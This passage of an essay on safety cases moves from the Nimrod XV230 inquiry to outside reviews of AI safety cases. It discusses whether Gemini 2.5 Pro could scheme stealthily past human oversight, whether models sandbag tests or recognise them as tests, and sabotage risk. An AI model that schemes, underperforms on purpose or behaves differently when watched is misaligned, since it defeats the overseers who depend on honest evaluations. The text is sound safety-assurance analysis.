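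The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence prepared its safety case between 2001 and 2005. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained. The ministry's team later rated the pipe hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Army Technology reported that, according to the officer who had led the ministry's team, an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable" and a higher grade would have led to further action.

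Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a fleet flies N hours without a particular kind of accident, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N per hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire, 15,000 of them involving in-flight refuelling. The full record would support a claim of less than one fire per 100,000 hours. But the fuel most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling, and the Nimrod's permanent equipment for that dated only from about 1989. For hours involving such refuelling, the record would support only a claim of less than one fire per 5,000 hours.

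Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the safety case never addressed the lack of fire suppression in the bay. A counterfactual assumption could have exposed this. If the team had assumed that fuel did reach the pipe and asked what would then stop a fire, they would have found that nothing would. Safety depended entirely on keeping fuel away from the pipe, in an aircraft with a history of leaks going back to the 1970s. However, people who treated the safety case as paperwork might have treated this question the same way.

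Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Authors described old aircraft as they were designed, without allowing for their age. Auditors paid more attention to whether people had followed the process than to whether the content was right. Authors argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. He wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" to discourage this. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, suggested that authors claim "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe", and say where controls still need work.

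Feakins and colleagues object to an influential proposal that AI developers review a risk case alongside a safety case, partly because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. They also point out that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. The York suggestion seems more useful than the new name "risk case", because an author who claims that a fire risk is controlled has to say what controls it.

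### What outside reviewers found in AI safety cases

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. According to the safety case, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is watching it) and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. It cites tests indicating that Gemini lacks the necessary abilities.

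Outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for publishing it and for stating the argument unusually clearly. Their main criticisms concern its assumptions.

An inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards, but DeepMind's argument about stealth depends on human oversight. A model needs exceptional stealth only if ordinary oversight would catch a less stealthy one. DeepMind supports that premise by observing that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. The analogy may not hold for AI systems, which can work faster than people, produce more than anyone can check and all make the same mistake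 at once.

The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed even though nobody was hiding anything. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers use as their financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show that harmful changes can get through oversight but are weaker evidence of how often deliberate ones would.

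DeepMind also left the setting vague. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which might give it abilities that the tests missed. They rated the test results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but weak support for the claim that it would lack the relevant abilities in actual use. The tests also could not rule out that Gemini had underperformed deliberately.

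These standards suit a safety case that a company uses to decide whether to deploy a model. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether DeepMind had used this safety case for that purpose or had written it as research. If it was research, some of the criticism describes work still to be done. But the premise about oversight would need better support in either case.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had more contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. One of its concerns in 2026 was that Claude Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests of its behaviour as tests. The agreed rating alone does not show that METR trusted some of the supporting premises less than Anthropic did.

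Feakins and colleagues found a similar weakness in the template for a safety case about hacking. The template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument that connects the two. A test report alone cannot show that attackers will find no new method. Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test before delivery is only one part of its safety case.

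### Defeaters and confidence

Reviewers record doubts like these as defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might not support it. "The model may have underperformed on purpose" is a defeater for an inability claim. The author can refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why. DeepMind listed several defeaters itself, but Barrett and colleagues criticize it for not estimating their size or explaining why they were acceptable.

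Some authors also express confidence in each claim as a probability and carry it up to the main conclusion. If all the parts of an argument have to hold and the doubts about them are independent, the confidences multiply. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies this to a fragment with seven parts:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the author has to be about 99.3% confident in each of the argument's seven parts, assuming they are independent. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A more cautious method, which does not require independence, adds up the doubts and gives 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 65%. Few premises about how criminals or future models will behave deserve 99.3% confidence, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

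A very low risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument for it, so even 95% confidence in that argument may be far too low. Suppose an author is 95% confident that a system meets the earlier objective of a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million, and that the chance would be one in a thousand if the author is wrong. The possibility of error alone contributes 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit.

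When a safety case deliberately assumes something false, any confidence in the case applies to the claim about what would happen if the assumption were true. In the hacking template, for example, the claim is that the model would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting "even absent safeguards".

Such a claim can greatly strengthen a safety case if it provides a second, separate route to the conclusion. Suppose an author is 80% confident that a model could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards, and 90% confident that the safeguards would prevent it if the model could. The author is wrong only if both fail:

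1 − (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.98

The 98% figure holds only if the two doubts are independent. If both claims rely on the same test of the model's abilities, and there is a 5% chance that the testers missed something that would defeat both claims, confidence cannot exceed 95%. A new kind of evidence can therefore raise confidence more than repeating the same test.

### What the author should disclose

Readers can judge a counterfactual assumption only if they know what the author removed, what stayed in place, why, which decision the result is for, and what the risk is with the safeguards on. For the AI service with two filters, the entry might read:

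| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Removed | The request filter, for all customers, from a date chosen in advance |
| Kept | The answer filter, and the same number and kind of attempts; no extra monitoring by staff |
| Reason | To find out how much the service depends on the request filter |
| Decision | Whether engineers may switch the filter off for up to a week of maintenance |
| Risk without the filter | 1.0 successful attempts a year |
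| Risk with the filter | 0.22 successful attempts a year |

A reader can now object to particular entries. For example, attackers might hear about the maintenance and try more often, in which case the author should not have kept the number of attempts fixed. A manager who wants to use the 1.0 to judge the answer filter as a backup can see that the author estimated it for another purpose. Because both risks are listed side by side, readers can also tell whether the 1.0 is a forecast.

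Two more entries would address criticisms that Barrett and colleagues made of DeepMind's case. The author should describe the system and its users precisely enough for a reviewer to know what the figures cover. The author should also state how long the figures remain valid and what would invalidate them, such as a new tool for the model or a cipher that more attackers are using.

Some of this information could help an attacker, for example by revealing which filter the service depends on most. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers say when confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. The company could publish the reason and the decision, and give the list of removed safeguards and the two risk figures only to the reviewers.
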